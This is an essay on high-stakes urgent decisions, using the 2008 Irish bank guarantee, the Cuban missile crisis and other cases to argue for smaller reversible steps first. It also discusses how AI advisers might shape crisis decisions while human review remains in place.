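The government announced the guarantee on 30 September without a law to back it. Parliament passed one within three days and approved the detailed scheme on 17 October. The minister named the covered banks on 29 October. For about a month, the state could in theory have dropped the plan or left out the weakest banks.

In practice, the government had hours at most to reverse the guarantee. The announcement led depositors to start moving money into Irish banks at once, and withdrawing the guarantee after that would have caused the run the government was trying to prevent. Cardiff told the inquiry that by then "we were beyond the no return point". An agency that looked only at the legal timetable would have called the decision reversible until late October.

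The banks were in far worse condition than the regulator had said. In *Net cost of banking stabilisation measures*, Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General estimates the net cost of rescuing them at €45.7 billion by the end of 2021, or about €10,000 for each person who lived in the country in 2008. Anglo and a smaller lender, Irish Nationwide, account for €37.3 billion of it. Creditors claimed only about €1.1 billion under the state's guarantee schemes. Most of the money went into the banks as new capital, because a government that had promised to pay a bank's debts could hardly let it fail.

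The state has since sold its shares in AIB and Bank of Ireland, and politicians sometimes say the rescue of the surviving banks broke even. The Irish Times objects in *Irish State is said to have ‘broken even’ on AIB* (2025) that this ignores inflation and interest, which came to €7.1 billion for AIB alone by 2021. The claim also leaves out the roughly €34.5 billion the state put into Anglo and Irish Nationwide, according to Waterford News & Star's *Will PTSB sale leave taxpayers in profit after bailing out the banks?*.

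The guarantee did not cause all of these losses, since the banks had already made the bad loans and any government would have protected ordinary depositors. Honohan told the inquiry that the state could have reduced the bill somewhat but certainly could not have avoided all of it.

### Could Ireland have waited until the weekend?

Ministers had smaller options. The central bank had arranged emergency lending for Anglo, and the inquiry found that every bank would have opened on Tuesday without a guarantee. AIB and Bank of Ireland each agreed to lend Anglo €5 billion until the weekend if the state guaranteed repayment. That guarantee would have covered €10 billion for five days, less than 3 percent of the amount the government guaranteed.

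John Hurley, the governor of the central bank, advised against relying on such loans. He thought the news would get out, and lenders would see that Anglo was in trouble and desert the other banks. Officials also feared that money spent to gain a day or two would be lost. Hurley warned that the government would have only one chance, because a failed first measure would destroy confidence in a second.

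Nyberg accepts that waiting carried serious risks but argues that buying time even until the weekend "would not have been an idle exercise". Officials could have examined the banks, considered nationalising the worst, and talked to other euro countries. A bill to nationalise a bank was nearly ready, and Cardiff thought parliament could have had it by Tuesday evening. With hindsight, Honohan would have given more thought to closing Anglo and Irish Nationwide while supporting the other four, though he did not say that ministers should have done it.

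The experience of two foreign banks suggests that secrecy would have mattered a great deal. In 2007 savers queued outside the British lender Northern Rock after they learned that the Bank of England was keeping it afloat. But in the same week as the Irish guarantee, the Belgian and Dutch central banks secretly lent Fortis, a much larger bank, as much as €61 billion, which kept it open until governments could break it up. Fortis also had the backing of three governments and a public promise of new capital, so the comparison makes the Irish alternative look a little better than it was.

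Waiting a few days would probably not have exposed the losses. PwC kept working through the autumn, again with figures from the banks' managers, and still reported that all six banks had been solvent at the end of September. But the delay would probably have produced a narrower guarantee, worked out by people who had slept and had a list of the debts.

Suppose that the extra days gave a one-in-four chance of a narrower guarantee that would save €10 billion, and that if waiting failed, it would set off a run costing an extra €30 billion. On these invented figures, ministers should wait only if the chance of such a run is below about 8 percent. Hurley evidently thought it was higher, and he may have been right. The surviving records contain no estimate of the risk of waiting or the possible cost of the guarantee.

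### Looking for a smaller step first

The Irish case suggests that a leader facing a decision that is both urgent and irreversible should first look for a smaller step that meets the deadline and keeps the larger choice open. Doctors do this when they put a patient on a ventilator for a trial period.

1. Write down exactly what the deadline threatens. In Dublin it was Anglo's ability to pay its lenders on Tuesday.
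2. Find the least that would prevent that loss, such as guaranteed loans until Saturday.
3. Ask whether the larger step will still be available afterwards, and how much more it might cost by then.
4. Decide when the smaller step ends and what happens if nobody has made a decision by that time.
5. Give named people the work that the extra time is for.
6. Prepare the larger step anyway, so that the government can take it within hours if the smaller one fails.

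The sixth item answers much of Hurley's worry. A government that lends to a bank for five days is taking a risk if it has nothing ready for when the loan ends. If it has already signed a guarantee, it can use it as soon as depositors start to queue.

John F. Kennedy used a similar approach in October 1962, after American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Several of his advisers wanted to bomb the sites at once. He deliberated in secret for six days, then announced a naval quarantine that stopped further weapons from arriving. The quarantine did not remove the missiles already there, but it left bombing and invasion available and gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to agree to withdraw them.

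### AI advice on whether to use force

In a few minutes, software could have sorted the €375 billion in Dublin by the date each debt fell due and calculated how much of it a narrower guarantee had to cover. It could not have determined what the banks' property loans were worth, because the regulator did not have that information either, and even an excellent analysis would have relied on the banks' own figures.

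Decisions to go to war raise the same problem with higher stakes. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute. They gave technology and regional experts an imaginary crisis in which China blockades Taiwan, then offered them an AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences.

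The experts wanted to know how the system worked and why it had recommended each action, rather than simply choosing from the list. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. AI gave them another source of advice whose trustworthiness they had to judge, and more material to read and check. Chivvis and Kavanagh therefore conclude that AI may slow a crisis decision as well as speed it up. They report no timings, so a government can't use the exercise to estimate the delay, and AI has improved greatly since 2024. Even if a much better system recommended bombing a port, a president would presumably still ask why.

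Some of that delay could be useful. Leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first option they hear and to agree with one another. An AI system can propose options that nobody has raised, or argue against the plan that everyone favours. But it can also add to the pressure to agree if people think it is nearly always right. One participant compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and a junior analyst may hesitate to contradict the system just as they might hesitate to contradict him.

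A rival's use of AI can also make its intentions harder to judge. If a Chinese ship rams an American one, officials may not know whether a captain chose to do it or a machine malfunctioned. They may assume it was deliberate because they expect machines to do what their designers intended. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans when the weapon used AI than when only a human operator was involved.

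Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, doubt that anyone can properly test AI for advising leaders on decisions such as whether to start a war. A leader often cannot specify what a good answer would look like, and afterwards nobody can know what would have happened if the leader had chosen differently. Müller and colleagues contrast this with an admiral who encrypts a message. The admiral knows what the tool is for, and can tell it has failed if the enemy turns up at the secret meeting point.

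Advice on the decision as a whole is harder to test than the predictions behind it. If software interprets troop movements as preparation for an attack, it should also be able to predict that field hospitals and blood supplies will reach the border within a week. Officials can check that prediction and, over the years, count how often such predictions come true. After a pre-emptive strike, nobody learns whether the attack was really coming. A smaller step lets the leader find out whether the software was right, which is another reason to look for one.

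AI may be most useful before a crisis starts. Sjøgren, who interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers for a 2022 study, found that they rely heavily on judgement and intuition in planning. People develop good intuition by practising and seeing the results, but few prime ministers have had to decide whether to go to war. Software could let a new leader practise on fifty simulated crises in a quiet month. The value of the practice would depend on the quality of the simulations, but a leader could at least learn which questions the software answers badly.

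### Eight decisions compared

The three criteria lead to different results for different decisions by heads of government. The table describes a typical case of each decision, and particular circumstances could move a decision to another track.

| Decision | Urgency | Reversibility | Stakes | Track and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing airspace | Minutes to hours | High: flights can resume within days | High if aircraft are in danger | Fast, with an expiry time, because a needless closure mostly costs money |
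| Ordering an evacuation | Hours to days | Partial: people can return, but some may die on the way | High whether the order is wrong or late | Fast for warnings and buses; an official orders people to leave |
| Freezing foreign assets | Hours, once the owner expects it | High at first, lower as trust erodes | Moderate to high | Fast for a freeze of a few days; slow for a long freeze or confiscation |
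| Guaranteeing banks | Hours | Very low once depositors rely on it | Very high | Slow for the guarantee; fast for loans that keep banks open meanwhile |
| Raising military alert | Minutes to hours | The order is easy to withdraw, a rival's response is not | Very high | Fast only for steps a rival can't see, such as calling in staff |
| Mobilising an army | Days | Low once neighbours respond | Very high | Slow, because there is usually time and others will copy it |
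| Striking first | Usually low; minutes if an attack is truly under way | None | Extreme | Slow, because a mistake starts a war |
| Recognising a new government | Usually low | Partial: courts and companies act on it | Moderate to high | Slow, because waiting costs little |

Closing airspace is the clearest candidate for acceleration. On 11 September 2001 American controllers ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land, and airlines began flying again two days later. Leaving airspace open can do much more harm. In July 2014 Ukraine had closed the airspace over its eastern war zone only up to 32,000 feet when a missile hit a Malaysian airliner at 33,000 feet, killing all 298 people on board.

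An evacuation looks just as reversible but is more dangerous. About 100 people died while fleeing Hurricane Rita in Texas in 2005, many from heat or in a fire on a bus carrying nursing home residents. Software can safely send buses towards a hospital before anyone has decided to evacuate it.

Freezing foreign assets is most urgent in the first hours. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves within days of the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and a public consultation would have given Russia time to move some of the money. Governments can take years to decide whether to keep it permanently, because it stays frozen in the meantime.

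Recognition of a government can wait because a government that holds power this week will usually hold it next week. From 2019, more than 50 states recognised Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's interim president, although he never controlled the country. The United States stopped recognising him in January 2023, after Venezuela's opposition ended his interim government.

### Whoever classifies the decision holds the power

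An official who can label a decision urgent can exclude most of the people who might object to it. Calling the crisis a shortage of cash that needed an answer by morning shaped what ministers in Dublin discussed. Dermot McCarthy, the government's most senior civil servant, later said that this made it harder to ask whether the banks were solvent. AI could concentrate that power. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the agencies with the most money to build the best systems, so a defence ministry's assumptions could end up in the advice that everyone receives.

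A government can divide this power but cannot remove it. It can classify common decisions in advance, before anyone knows who will gain. For other decisions, the official who asks for the fast track should have to justify it in writing, as an officer would for a hurried strike, and someone from another department should have to agree. Other ministries should be able to query the same software directly instead of receiving a summary from its owner. A prime minister could still override all this, but would leave a record of doing so, which the Irish inquiry did not have.

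### Reversible steps can provoke or commit

Kennedy's quarantine of Cuba nearly went wrong on 27 October 1962, when American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The destroyers' crews did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and by one officer's account its captain ordered the torpedo prepared for firing. Recalling bombers after a false alarm can also be dangerous, because it can leave a country exposed.

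Russia's mobilisation in 1914 shows how quickly a decision can become irreversible. Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilisation on 29 July but cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor. He could still do so because the order had not yet gone out. He ordered mobilisation again the next day, and Germany responded, declaring war on 1 August.

A risky step should be compared with the other choices, since none of them is free of risk. Bombing Cuba would have killed Soviet soldiers within minutes, so the quarantine was still the safer choice. Leaders can also make a step less provocative. The first ship the Americans boarded was a Lebanese-registered freighter under Soviet charter, which let Kennedy enforce the quarantine without sending armed sailors onto a Soviet ship. If every available step would be as provocative as the final one, the method does not help, and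 the leader has to weigh the final choice directly.

### An adversary can manufacture urgency

People who gain from a hasty decision have good reason to set a deadline. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands. In the Carnegie exercise, the experts considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Even if officials suspected the video was fake, the public might demand action before anyone could prove it, and might keep demanding action afterwards.

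Friendly advisers can do the same without lying. Cardiff told the inquiry that AIB and Bank of Ireland asked for a very broad guarantee that would cover them and supplied wording for it, although the bankers' memories conflict. He warned Cowen that the banks would be laughing at the government if it accepted their draft, and Cowen had him rewrite it.

A leader can ask what would physically happen if the deadline passed. When an ultimatum expires, the other side still has to decide whether to carry out its threat, so the deadline is a reason to prepare but not always a reason to give in. If the video might be fake, the best response makes sense whether or not it is real. Within an hour, the president could telephone Taipei, ask for a live appearance and bring crews back to their ships so that they are ready if the arrest turns out to be real.

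### If the AI gives better advice

If an AI system judges better than ministers, human review causes deaths, both by delaying decisions and by letting people reject good advice. This objection to human review is stronger than it was a few years ago, and for some decisions it is right.

Suppose software recommends whether to evacuate a town in each of 100 storms and is wrong about five. Officials review every case and overrule the software ten times, correcting four of its mistakes but reversing six good recommendations. The number of errors rises from five to seven, and the review delays every order. A government with such a record should let the software issue warnings without case-by-case review and have officials study its mistakes between storms.

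That argument depends on having a record of 100 storms. No country has a comparable record of first strikes or bank guarantees, so even if the software were better, a president would have no good way to know. The president also has to choose how many of the country's own soldiers to risk to protect another country's civilians. If software made that choice badly, voters could not remove it as they could a president.

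An AI adviser that is better at judging whether to strike should also be better at finding alternatives. A president who receives a recommendation to attack tonight can ask the same system for the best option that would still allow an attack tomorrow, and for an estimate of what would be lost by waiting. Sometimes no such option will exist. The president should still ask a second system, run by a different agency, the same question before giving the order.
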